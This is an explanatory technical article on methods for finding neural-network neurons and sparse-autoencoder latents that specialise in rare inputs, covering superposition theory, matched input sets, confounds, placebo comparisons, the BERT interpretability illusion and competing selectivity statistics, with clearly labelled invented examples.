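# Identifying neurons specialised to rare inputs in neural networks

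## What it means for a neuron to specialise in rare inputs

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, using numbers called weights that training has adjusted to fit a body of data. A neuron is, roughly, a place in the network where one of the intermediate numbers is computed. Researchers have found neurons that appear to respond mainly to uncommon inputs: infrequent words, odd photographs, sometimes a single training example. This finding would be useful if it held up, because language models tend to handle rare words poorly. If a few identifiable neurons were responsible for processing those words, researchers could inspect, repair or remove those neurons. But a neuron can be "specialised" in at least three senses and an input can be "rare" in at least four, so two papers that both report specialised neurons may be describing unrelated things.

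### Neurons, activations and loss

Most of the work on language concerns transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. Successive layers update these vectors. Part of the updating happens in multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, write as

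MLP(x) = W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the vector at one position, W_in and W_out are matrices of weights, b_in and b_out are vectors of constants, and φ is a fixed non-linear function, typically GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. A neuron is one entry of φ(W_in x + b_in). To compute its value on an input, called its activation, the layer multiplies x by one row of W_in, adds a constant and applies φ. The layer then multiplies the activation by one column of W_out and adds the product to its output. The row determines what the neuron responds to, and the column determines how that response changes the layer's output, so a study that measures only what a neuron responds to has not measured its effect on the output.

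Papers differ in what they call a neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the word for the value before φ is applied, while *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a channel of an image network, meaning one filter applied across the whole image. GELU almost never outputs exactly zero, so saying that a neuron "fires" requires a threshold that its activation must exceed.

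Training adjusts a network to lower its loss. For a language model, the loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, so improvements on rare tokens count for little. If a token appears once in 100,000 and the model raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the average loss falls by about 0.00004. Raising the probability of a token that appears once in 20 from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the average by about 0.001, some 25 times as much.

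Single neurons often mix several concepts, so many researchers now study a second kind of unit. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that they train to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common form:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the autoencoder's input vector, and x̂ is its reconstruction of x. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, and training minimises the squared distance between x̂ and x. Another version drops TopK and instead penalises the total size of the entries. Each entry of z is a latent. There can be far more latents than entries in x, but only a few are active at once. The hope is that each latent then stands for one thing, and early examples included "Arabic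 text" and citations in scientific papers. "Unit" here means either a neuron or a latent.

### Four meanings of "rare"

The simplest kind of rare input is an infrequent token. Liu and colleagues count how often each token occurs and exclude the very rarest tokens because they behaved erratically. They call a remaining token rare if its frequency is below the 15th percentile.

A concept can be rare even when the words that express it are common. Peng and colleagues show a latent for the Byzantine Empire that responds to "Eastern Roman Empire" and to equivalents in French and Spanish. All three English words are common, so counting tokens would not identify the concept.

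In work on image classifiers, rare inputs are often those from an under-represented group, typically one defined by a combination of features that are each common. You et al. use Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Waterbirds and land backgrounds are each common in the set, but a waterbird on land is rare. Their network correctly classified over 97% of the training images in each majority group, compared with 48% and 70% in the two minority groups.

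Finally, "rare" can mean a single unusual example. The usual concern here is memorisation. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) informally defines a learning algorithm as having memorised an example's label if the model predicts that label after training on the full dataset but would be unlikely to do so after training without that example.

Experiments suggest that the neurons most important to a minority group can differ from those most important to single examples in it. You et al. picked the channels with the largest loss gradient for each group (those where a small change would most alter that group's loss) and zeroed up to three of them. Training accuracy changed by as much as 11.96 percentage points for minority groups and at most 2.15 for majority groups. *FairDropout* (2025) instead identified the neurons most critical to individual images in a dataset of celebrity faces.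 Flipping the prediction took fewer neurons for minority-group images than for other images. Yet dropping those neurons changed the worst-served group's training accuracy less than dropping the neurons critical to other groups' images did. Those neurons may have carried information about single images rather than the group, though the datasets and selection rules differ too much to compare the two studies directly.

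Language models add a further complication, because each token is first a target to predict and then an input. In the text "The element with atomic number 40 is", every token is ordinary, but the correct continuation, "zirconium", is rare. At the next step, "zirconium" is part of the input, and the model has to predict something common, such as a comma. A neuron could help with one of these steps and be useless for the other. Liu and colleagues measure each neuron's effect on the loss at rare tokens that the model has to predict, so their "rare-token neurons", if they are specialists, specialise in rare outputs.

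### Three claims about the unit

Suppose a researcher defines rare inputs as infrequent tokens that the model reads, and these make up 80,000 of every 1,000,000 tokens in ordinary text, or 8%. That share is high but plausible for the whole tail. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, gives 5–10% of a dataset as an example of the share that low-frequency subpopulations hold. The researcher might then say that a neuron fires rarely, that it fires mainly on rare inputs, or that the model needs it for rare inputs. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false, as three invented neurons show.

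| Invented neuron | Tokens it fires on, per 1,000,000 | Rare share of those | Rise in loss after rare tokens, if removed | Rise after common tokens, if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 65,000 | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 700,000 | 8% | 0.50 | 0.001 |

Neuron A responds to the word "the" immediately after a semicolon. It fires rarely and only on a common token, and the model performs just as well without it.

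Neuron B responds to rare tokens in general, firing on 60,000 of the 80,000 and also on 5,000 common ones. Although most of its firings are on rare inputs, it fires fairly often, on 6.5% of all text. Removing it changes nothing, because another neuron carries the same signal.

Neuron C lowers the probability of a few very common next words. It is active most of the time, and rare tokens make up 8% of its firings, the same as their share of the text. Removing it barely changes the loss after common tokens, because other neurons also suppress those next words, but the loss rises sharply after rare tokens, where the other neurons don't. A search for specialists based on activations alone would select neuron B but miss neuron C.

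Neuron A also shows that the choice of what counts as "rare" can affect whether a neuron is judged a specialist. "The" after a semicolon is a common token but an infrequent pattern. If a researcher defines the rare concept by looking at what the neuron fires on, every neuron that seldom fires is a rare-concept specialist by definition, and calling it one adds nothing to the observation that it seldom fires.

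In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction among claims about what networks represent. They set out six levels, from "some decoder can extract this from the activations better than a guess" up to causal use and full mechanistic explanation. They warn that one level does not imply the next. Claims about when a unit fires belong near the bottom. Showing that the model needs the unit requires an intervention, usually ablation (replacing the unit's activation with another value to see what changes).

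### Why a network might build such units, or might not

A feature is any property of the input that a network represents. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* points out that a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. Some features must share a neuron or go without one, and the question is whether rare features are among them.

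Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to understand completely. The input x lists n features, each zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and is trained to reconstruct it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. Representing a feature reduces the error (they call this feature benefit), but letting feature directions overlap increases it (interference). Because ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, two features that point in exactly opposite directions interfere only when both are present.

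Shi and colleagues consider two independent on-or-off features and a single dimension to store them in. Suppose the common feature is present on 20% of inputs and the rare one on 0.1%. If the network stores only the common feature, it errs whenever the rare one appears, which gives an expected 0.001 errors per input. If it stores the common feature as +1 and the rare one as −1, the two cancel when they coincide, which happens on 0.02% of inputs. Both readings are then wrong, so the expected number of errors is 0.0004 per input. In general, the expected number of errors is r if the network stores only the common feature and 2cr if the features share the dimension, where r and c are the rare and common frequencies. Sharing therefore produces fewer errors whenever c is below one half, however rare the rare feature is.

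Now add a second common feature, also present on 20% of inputs, and a second dimension.

| Layout | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Each common feature alone, rare feature dropped | 0.001 |
| One common feature alone, the other sharing with the rare one | 0.0004 |
| Rare feature alone, the two common ones sharing | 0.08 |

Giving the rare feature its own dimension produces 200 times as much error as letting it share one, because the common features then have to share with each other and constantly interfere. A separate dimension would be better only if an error on the rare feature mattered more than about 400 times as much as an error on a common one.

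When more features share the same space, a network can stop representing a rare one altogether. Elhage and colleagues trained models with five equally important features in two dimensions, each present on 5% of inputs, and the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the neighbouring directions moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network stopped representing it, and the other four features rearranged themselves into two opposite pairs. This happens because neighbouring directions in the pentagon partly agree, so a common feature appearing alone produces some false signal for the rare one. The resulting error grows as the common feature becomes more frequent, while the benefit of representing the rare feature shrinks as it becomes rarer.

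Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer so that its dimensions could be interpreted as individual neurons, then trained five neurons to represent ten features. How the features were assigned to neurons depended on how often they were present. When each feature was present at least 50% of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. Between roughly 20% and 50%, three features had their own neurons and three more shared the other two. By 5–8%, every neuron was polysemantic. This is probably the most direct theoretical reason to doubt that a network would dedicate a neuron to one rare feature, but the experiment has limits. All ten features were equally rare, so a rare feature never had to compete with common ones for the same neuron, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

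Later theory mostly agrees. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and frequent ones as more likely to need clean directions. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), where features differ in frequency, a network without superposition ideally keeps the most frequent features and ignores the rest. A polysemantic neuron does not prove that the network lacked room for its features, though. Shi and colleagues note that rotating non-overlapping directions is enough to make every neuron respond to several features, and that random initialisation can put two features on one neuron even when there is room for both.

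The case for specialised neurons rests on features that cover many rare inputs, whereas the disadvantages above concern one rare input at a time. Neuron B responds to infrequent tokens as a class. Even if each of these tokens appears only once in 100,000, together they account for 8% of the text, which is enough to have a non-negligible effect on the average loss. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* similarly argues that long-tailed data contain so many rare and atypical cases that a model may have to memorise some of them to come close to the best achievable error. A neuron therefore seems more likely to detect that a token is rare than to detect any particular rare token, although this argument doesn't show that one neuron would do so rather than many.

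A sparse autoencoder can have many more latents than the layer has dimensions. This gives a rare concept a better chance of having its own latent, though that latent may also fire on other inputs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on synthetic data, with the latents divided into groups that each had their own target firing rate. A feature of frequency f tended to be learned by a latent whose target rate was between f and about √f. For a feature present in one input in 10,000, the upper end of that range is one in 100. If a latent actually fired at that rate, at most 1% of its firings could be on inputs containing the feature.

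## Choosing the rare and common inputs to compare

To test whether a neuron specialises in rare inputs, researchers compare its behaviour on a set of rare inputs with its behaviour on a set of common ones. If the sets differ in anything besides rarity, that difference may explain the result. The main example below is rare words, but the same problem arises with rare images or concepts.

### Counting in the training data

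A word's frequency should be measured in the model's training data, since any specialised neuron would have developed through training on that data. "Stdout" is rare in novels but common in computer code, so a frequency list compiled from books would misclassify it as rare for a model trained on both.

When a model's training data are public, researchers can now directly count how often a phrase occurs in them. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexes four open corpora containing 5 trillion tokens in total. The index is a suffix array, which lists every position in a corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and the distance between the first and the last gives the count. Counting a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index also returns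 the documents containing the phrase, which researchers need for sampling contexts. One of the four corpora is the Pile, the training data of the Pythia language models. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation now lists an index of about 4.6 trillion tokens for a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

These token counts depend on how a tokenizer splits the text, so Liu, Min and colleagues had to index the Pile a second time for models with a different tokenizer. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by indexing the raw bytes of 46 terabytes of text. But a search of raw bytes for "yak" also finds "kayak". Adding a space on each side of "yak" excludes "kayak" but also misses every "yak" followed by a comma.

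Concepts are harder to count because people can express them in many ways. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search over 1.4 trillion tokens that also finds phrases similar in meaning to the query, even if they have a different number of tokens. The search takes no more than 0.28 seconds for 95% of such queries. It should give better counts for concepts like the Byzantine Empire, although it could still miss translations and indirect descriptions. For single memorised passages, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches a model's output word for word against its full training data.

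If the training data are not public, the researcher has to count in a substitute corpus, and a phrase's frequency can differ between substitutes. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* documentation gives 893,632 occurrences of "University of Washington" in a web crawl from early 2025 and 3,202,538 in DCLM, a filtered web corpus. Dividing by the corpus sizes that Xu and colleagues report gives about 0.10 and 0.19 occurrences per million bytes, so the phrase is roughly twice as frequent in the filtered text. A difference of that size could move a word near the cut-off between rare and common to the other side. One precaution is to count in two substitutes and keep only the words that are rare in both or common in both.

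### Cut-offs, contexts and held-back data

A percentile cut-off is ambiguous unless the researcher says whether it is a percentile of the vocabulary or of the text. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, which is roughly true of natural language (Zipf's law). The rarest half of the vocabulary then makes up only about 6% of the text. If the researcher instead counts as rare the least frequent tokens that together make up half the text, this includes all but the 170 or so most common tokens.

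Leaving a gap between the sets also helps, since words just either side of a single cut-off hardly differ in frequency. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) reports both kinds of rule for the same study, with a split at the 50th percentile in the main text and fewer than 100 against more than 10,000 occurrences in the appendix. A gap makes counting errors less important, but words at the two extremes also differ more in length, topic and other ways. Using several frequency bands shows whether a neuron's response changes steadily with frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used four bands, with frequencies counted in the models' own training data.

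The next step is to choose contexts for each word. If a word occurs 80 times and 60 of those are in copies of one web page, a random sample mostly measures the neuron's response to that page. Removing duplicates and limiting the number of contexts per document prevent this. Liu took 20 contexts for each pair of words, from news, literature and technical writing.

Neurons' measured responses can depend more on the mix of contexts in the prompts than on which particular prompts are sampled. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measured how neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model of program code, respond to elements of the Python language such as "for" loops. He generated the prompts and recorded their properties, including length, nesting and surrounding code. Changing only the proportions of these properties typically moved the pattern of responses 2.34 times as far as drawing new prompts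 in the same proportions. He took the proportions from 253,398 public Python files because OpenCoder's developers had not released its training data, and he did not measure how well the files represent that data.

Finally, the researcher should choose the neuron and the firing threshold on one part of the data and test them on the rest. Each word and each document should be assigned entirely to one part. If "zirconium" appears in both, a neuron that responds only to "zirconium" can be mistaken for a general rare-word neuron.

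Holding data back reduces the risk of mistaking a chance pattern for a real one, but it doesn't help with a difference that is present in both the held-out data and the rest. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives an example from sparse autoencoders. For each of 36 autoencoders and 26 letters, the study looked for a latent matching the tokens that begin with that letter. In 55% of cases, the latent covered almost all of those tokens (median recall 0.97), but it covered 2.7 times as many tokens as begin with the letter. On these figures, only about a third of the tokens it covered began with the letter. The others had the letter near the start, and scores on held-out tokens did not reveal the discrepancy.

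### Properties that come with rarity

A confound is a property that differs between the rare and common sets and also affects the neuron's activation. Researchers have three standard ways to control for one. In matching, they pair each rare input with a common input that has the same value of the property. In stratifying, they compare rare and common inputs within each value of the property, then average the differences. In regression, they fit an equation that predicts the activation from rarity and the other properties, then read off the coefficient on rarity.

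| Property | How rare words tend to differ | False specialist | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | More letters | A neuron for long words | Match to within one letter, or include length in a regression |
| Capitals | More often capitalised | A neuron for capital letters | Stratify into capitalised and lower-case words |
| Fragments | Split into more tokens | A neuron for the middles of words | Match on the number of tokens, and read the activation at the same one |
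| Proper names | More surnames and place names | A neuron for names | Compare rare names with common names |
| Topic | More technical and foreign-language text | A neuron for chemistry | Match within the same document |
| Position | Less often at the start of a sentence | A neuron for later positions | Match on place in the sentence and in the whole text |
| Predictability | Harder to guess from context | A neuron for surprising words | Stratify by the probability another model gave the word |

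Fragments are easy to overlook because the pieces of a rare word may be common tokens. A tokenizer might split "zirconium" into three pieces, the last of which also ends "titanium" and "aquarium". A neuron that responds to this ending would fire on many rare words, even though the ending is a common token.

Predictability is a more difficult case, because a word's rarity is part of what makes it hard to predict. Matching on predictability changes the comparison from a test of whether the neuron responds more to rare words into a test of whether it responds more to rare words than to common words that are equally surprising in their contexts. Both tests are reasonable, but only the second distinguishes a neuron that responds to rare words from one that responds to surprising words. The probabilities used for matching should preferably come from another model, since the neuron under study may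 affect its own model's predictions.

Matching rare and common tokens on some properties can leave others unbalanced. Liu matched each rare token to a common one within one character of its length, with the same part of speech and position in the sentence, and where possible the same grammatical role. Matching on part of speech probably removes much of the difference in how often proper names appear in the two groups. The listed criteria don't include capital letters, word fragments or predictability, so a neuron that responds to any of these could still appear to be specialised to rare tokens.

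Researchers should check the balance of the finished sets as well as the matching rule, because sets that were planned to match can still differ. Wilam compared each Python element with the same token used in another way, such as "for" inside a comment, and intended the surrounding code to be equally varied in both sets. He planned for the frequency of any other statement nearby to differ by at most 15 percentage points between the sets, but for eight kinds of statement the largest difference was between 19 and 68 points. Reweighting the prompts to remove the difference changed the list of most responsive neurons for "with" statements, but not for "for" loops.

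Some rare inputs may have no match in the common set. If the rare set contains many 14-letter words and the common set contains none, matching discards those words, and the conclusion applies only to shorter ones. A regression would keep the long words, but it assumes that the effect of length continues in the same way beyond the lengths that both sets share.

### A rare-word neuron that responds to capitals

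In an invented example, a neuron is tested on two sets of 1,000 words in context, one rare and one common. The rare set has 600 capitalised words, mostly names, while the common set has 100. The table shows how many words in each set the neuron fires on.

| Words | Rare set | Common set |
|---|---|---|
| All | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 135 of 1,000 (13.5%) |
| Capitalised | 540 of 600 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
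| Lower-case | 20 of 400 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |

The top row looks like good evidence for a rare-word neuron, which fires about four times as often on rare words. Within each of the other rows, rarity makes no difference. Matching gives the same answer: a new common set with 600 capitalised and 400 lower-case words would also produce firing on 56%. A regression on these data gives

share firing = 0.05 + 0.85 × capitalised + 0 × rare

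where "capitalised" and "rare" are each 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The capitalised share differs by 0.5 between the original sets, and 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, which is the whole gap between 56% and 13.5%.

This correction could introduce a new confound. Capitalised common words often begin a sentence ("The", "When"), whereas rare names can appear anywhere in one. If the neuron also responded to the start of a sentence, the new common set would exaggerate its response to common words. The researcher should therefore match the sets on both capitalisation and position, using common words such as "March" or "President" that can be capitalised mid-sentence.

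Another option is to change the capitals directly, comparing "zirconium" with "Zirconium" in the same sentence. This holds the word and its context fixed, but it may change the tokens. Wilam found a similar problem with spaces. In OpenCoder, "for" at the start of an unindented line and "for" on an indented line are different tokens, with almost unrelated input vectors (a cosine similarity of 0.056). He listed the 5% of neurons that responded most to each version of the loop, and the two lists overlapped by 0.49, compared with about 0.84 for lists from two separate draws of prompts for the same version. A change in the neuron's activation after changing a word's capitals could therefore reflect a new token as well as a new capital.

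### Placebo comparisons

A placebo comparison applies the same procedure to two sets that don't differ in rarity. Any difference it finds must have another cause.

For the capital-letter neuron, a researcher could build both sets from common words, with 60% capitalised in the first and 10% in the second. The neuron would fire on 56% of the first set and 13.5% of the second. This reproduces the original result without rare words, so capitals are enough to explain it. A researcher can only build this kind of placebo after thinking of the confound.

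Another kind divides the rare set at random into two halves. Both halves contain the same mixture of words, so the difference between them shows how much the measure varies by chance. The capital-letter neuron would fire on about 56% of each half, so the original gap of 42.5 points would look large by comparison, even though rarity played no part in it. Comparing random halves can therefore reveal sampling error but not a confound. Shuffling the "rare" and "common" labels has the same limitation, because it spreads the capitals evenly across the two groups along with the rare words.

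Wilam ran a shuffled-label test and a split-half test on 31 Python elements, and for every element the real difference was at least six times the 95th percentile of the placebo differences. "With" statements passed both tests, even though differences in the surrounding code had affected which neurons he listed for them.

### The BERT interpretability illusion

Confounds can also come from the choice of corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an earlier language model that produces a vector for each token using the words on both sides of it. They used "neuron" to mean an entry of the final-layer vector at a marker placed before each sentence. These are not MLP neurons in the sense used here, but interpreting them poses much the same problem.

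They used four data sets: questions from the website Quora, question-and-passage pairs based on Wikipedia, ordinary Wikipedia sentences, and sentences from books. For each entry and data set, they collected the sentences with the highest activations, and annotators described any pattern they found in each collection. Randomly chosen sentences served as a baseline, because people can find patterns even in unrelated sentences.

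An entry often appeared to encode a single, simple concept in one data set but something else in another. Entry 221 was the main example. Annotators found an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns per entry across the four data sets. Weighted combinations of entries produced the same illusion, so the cause was not specific to single entries.

Bolukbasi and colleagues considered three explanations. One is that each data set covers only a narrow part of possible English. The Quora data set contains questions, for example, and a quite different kind of sentence might activate an entry more strongly than any of them. Another is that sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors in BERT, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be near each other and to share a topic. They can look like evidence for a concept even if the direction as a whole doesn't represent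 one. The third is annotator error, which the random sentences help to estimate.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the illusion to subtle polysemanticity: a neuron has several meanings, and each data set reveals a different one. This is compatible with the narrow-data explanation. Under the geometric explanation, however, a direction could produce a clear pattern on every data set even without having several well-defined meanings.

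Some units may be less vulnerable to this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next token, and argued that these should behave more consistently across contexts than the entries in the BERT study. The prompts that activated these neurons most came from at least two of the smaller data sets that make up the Pile. This is some reassurance, but two data sets are not many, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text.

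A more recent experiment on sparse autoencoders found another source of instability, the choice of text. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used latents from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a newer multilingual model. One language model described each latent from text that activated it, and another judged how well the description fitted the latent's behaviour. The researchers repeated this with text from the Pile, Wikipedia, GitHub and C4, a corpus of web pages. On one of their four scores, the ten best-described latents on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than two random lists would.

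Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that a latent may score differently on Wikipedia and GitHub because it really is specific to one domain. They argue that this can't explain the difference between the Pile and C4, since both are general web text, but the Pile also contains code and academic papers, which weakens this argument. They have stronger evidence from drawing different examples from the same corpus. On three of the four scores, the top-ten lists from two draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or less.

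The experiment measured how well descriptions scored rather than whether a latent appeared to change its meaning, so it is not a direct repeat of the BERT study. The descriptions themselves stayed much alike on an automatic measure of similarity. But the results suggest that a repeat of the BERT study on a newer model should take at least two samples from each data set. Otherwise, a difference between two samples could be mistaken for a difference between Wikipedia and books.

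### Reading a neuron from its strongest activations

The BERT study relied on a common shortcut, looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking what they share. This is especially risky for claims about rare inputs. Suppose a neuron fires on 50,020 tokens in a sample of 1,000,000. Its 20 strongest activations are all on rare words, but only 4,000 of the other 50,000 are. Someone who reads only the top 20 would call it a rare-word neuron, even though rare words make up only about 8% of its firings. If they also make up about 8% of the text, the neuron is no more likely to fire on a rare word than on a common one.

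The shortcut can also miss a real specialist, because if the corpus contains no examples of a rare concept, the top 20 must be something else. Van der Ben and colleagues found that 258 of the Pythia latents they sampled fired at least once on the Pile, but only 215 did on Wikipedia.

Automated descriptions have often had the same weakness. A 2023 method used GPT-4 to describe what a neuron's most activating inputs had in common. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the method's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL by finding strings that fitted a description and checking whether the neuron fired on them. The results were discouraging. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites work showing that explanations based only on the strongest activations are easy to manipulate.

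Asking people to judge a description against the same top inputs doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this ignores weaker activations and inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron. It instead measures the correlation between description and activation across all inputs. *Circuit Insights* (2025) samples from a unit's whole range of activations to find out what else the unit responds to, and groups the examples by the computations that produced their activations. Weaker activations need particular attention when a neuron is suspected of specialising in rare words, because many common words could also activate it weakly.

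## Measuring how selectively a neuron responds

After choosing the rare and common sets, a researcher reduces a neuron's behaviour on them to a number. Several statistics do this, and they can rank the same two neurons in opposite orders. This often happens because only some of them account for the base rate, the share of rare inputs in ordinary data.

### Why the base rate matters

Take two invented neurons. The "broad" neuron fires on 80% of rare inputs and 2% of common ones, while the "strict" neuron fires on 60% of rare inputs and 0.01% of common ones. If one input in 1,000 is rare, a million ordinary inputs give these counts:

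| | Broad neuron | Strict neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Firings on the 1,000 rare inputs | 800 | 600 |
| Firings on the 999,000 common inputs | 19,980 | 100 |
| Share of firings on rare inputs (precision) | 3.85% | 86% |

The broad neuron is 40 times as likely to fire on a rare input as on a common one, but common inputs are so numerous that they account for about 25 of every 26 firings. If p is the share of rare inputs on which a neuron fires (its recall), q is the share of common inputs on which it fires, and b is the base rate, then

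precision = bp / (bp + (1 − b)q)

A test set with equal numbers of rare and common inputs in effect sets b to one half. On 1,000 of each, the broad neuron would fire on 800 rare inputs and about 20 common ones, so 98% of its firings would be on rare inputs, compared with almost 100% for the strict neuron. The gap between the two neurons, previously 4% against 86%, shrinks to about two points.

Researchers can still measure p and q on separate sets and then put the natural base rate into the formula, but the common set needs to be large. The strict neuron has a 90% chance of not firing on any of 1,000 common inputs, and taking q to be zero would then give a precision of 100% at every base rate.

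The base rate also depends on what counts as rare. If rare tokens as a class make up 8% of the text, the broad neuron's precision rises to 78%. For a single word that appears once in 100,000 tokens, even the strict neuron's precision is under 6%. A neuron with the same firing rates could therefore be decent at detecting rare words in general but poor at detecting any particular one.

### Eight statistics

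To keep the arithmetic simple, we count each activation as 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't. The neuron's mean activation on a set of inputs is then its firing rate on that set.

The **difference in means**, μ_rare − μ_common, measures the absolute gap between a neuron's mean activations on rare and common inputs. For on-or-off activations, it is p − q. For real-valued activations, it depends on their scale, which can be arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes the difference in means ten times as large without changing the network's output.

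The **area under the ROC curve** (AUC) avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the activations. The curve plots p against q as the firing threshold falls, and the area under it is

AUC = P(a_rare > a_common) + ½ P(a_rare = a_common)

where a_rare and a_common are the activations on a randomly chosen input of each kind. For on-or-off activations this equals (1 + p − q)/2, so it ranks neurons exactly as the difference in means does. It is very forgiving of false alarms. Cutting the broad neuron's firing rate on common inputs from 2% to 0.01% would raise its precision from 4% to 89%, but its AUC by only 0.01.

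The **standardised difference** is the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation s, where s² is the average of the two sets' variances, weighted by set size. Even a tiny difference can score highly if the neuron's response varies very little within each set. In data with the natural base rate, common inputs get 99.9% of the weight. The strict neuron hardly varies on them, so its s is much smaller than the broad neuron's (0.018 against 0.14) and it scores far higher. On a balanced set, the broad neuron scores higher instead.

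A related measure, Welch's t, divides the difference by its standard error, so it also grows with the amount of data. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used it in *The LLM Language Network* to look for units specialised in language. They compared activations on 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, using the entries of each transformer layer's output vector rather than MLP neurons. In ten models, ablating the top 0.125% of units harmed performance on language tests much more than ablating random ones. The ablation is the persuasive evidence, because any ranking has a top 0.125%, even if no unit is specialised. The comparison doesn't separate language from rarity, however, since the models had presumably almost never seen the non-words.

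The **ratio of firing rates**, p/q, rewards silence on common inputs. It has a simple connection to precision:

precision / (1 − precision) = (p/q) × b / (1 − b)

If one input in 1,000 is rare, a neuron's firing rate on rare inputs must be 999 times its rate on common inputs for half its firings to be on rare inputs. This ratio doesn't measure recall. A neuron that fires on one rare input in 1,000 and one common input in ten million has a ratio of 10,000 but misses 99.9% of the rare inputs. If the neuron never fires on the common set, the ratio has no finite value.

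The **class selectivity index** is (μ_rare − μ_common) / (μ_rare + μ_common). For on-or-off activations, it ranks neurons in the same order as the ratio, but large ratios all score close to 1. The broad neuron's score of 0.951 is close to the maximum of 1, but at this base rate a neuron needs 0.998 for half its firings to be on rare inputs.

To calculate **average precision**, the researcher lowers the threshold step by step and averages the precision at each step, weighted by the recall gained there:

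AP = Σ (recall_k − recall_(k−1)) × precision_k

This measure is higher when a neuron's strongest activations are on rare inputs. A random ranking scores about b, the fraction of rare inputs in the dataset, so scores from balanced and natural datasets are not comparable.

**Mutual information** measures how much learning whether the neuron fired reduces uncertainty about whether the input is rare:

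I = Σ P(f, k) log₂ [P(f, k) / (P(f)P(k))]

Here f is "fires" or "doesn't fire", k is "rare" or "common", and the sum runs over all four combinations. The result is in bits. It doesn't show which kind of input the neuron fires on, so a neuron that fires on every common input and no rare one gets the maximum score. That maximum depends on the proportion of inputs that are rare. When one input in 1,000 is rare, the total uncertainty about whether an input is rare is 0.0114 bits, and no neuron can score higher than that. The broad neuron's 0.0038 bits is a third of this maximum.

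The last statistic, the **entropy of firing across categories**, suits comparisons of several kinds of input. If p_k is the firing rate on category k, the researcher divides each rate by the sum of all the rates to get shares s_k, then calculates

H = −Σ s_k log s_k

Low entropy means that a neuron's firing rates are concentrated in a few categories. The entropy is calculated as if every category were equally common, so it doesn't depend on how often each category occurs. It also doesn't depend on how often the neuron fires overall, so a neuron that fires once in a million rare inputs and never on a common one gets a perfect score of zero.

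| Statistic | Test set | Broad neuron | Strict neuron | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Either | 0.78 | 0.60 | Broad |
| AUC | Either | 0.89 | 0.80 | Broad |
| Standardised difference | Balanced | 2.6 | 1.7 | Broad |
| | Natural | 5.6 | 32.5 | Strict |
| Ratio of firing rates | Either | 40 | 6,000 | Strict |
| Class selectivity index | Either | 0.951 | 0.9997 | Strict |
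| Average precision | Balanced | 0.88 | 0.80 | Broad |
| | Natural | 0.031 | 0.515 | Strict |
| Mutual information (bits) | Balanced | 0.54 | 0.40 | Broad |
| | Natural | 0.0038 | 0.0059 | Strict |
| Entropy (bits, lower is better) | Either | 0.165 | 0.002 | Strict |

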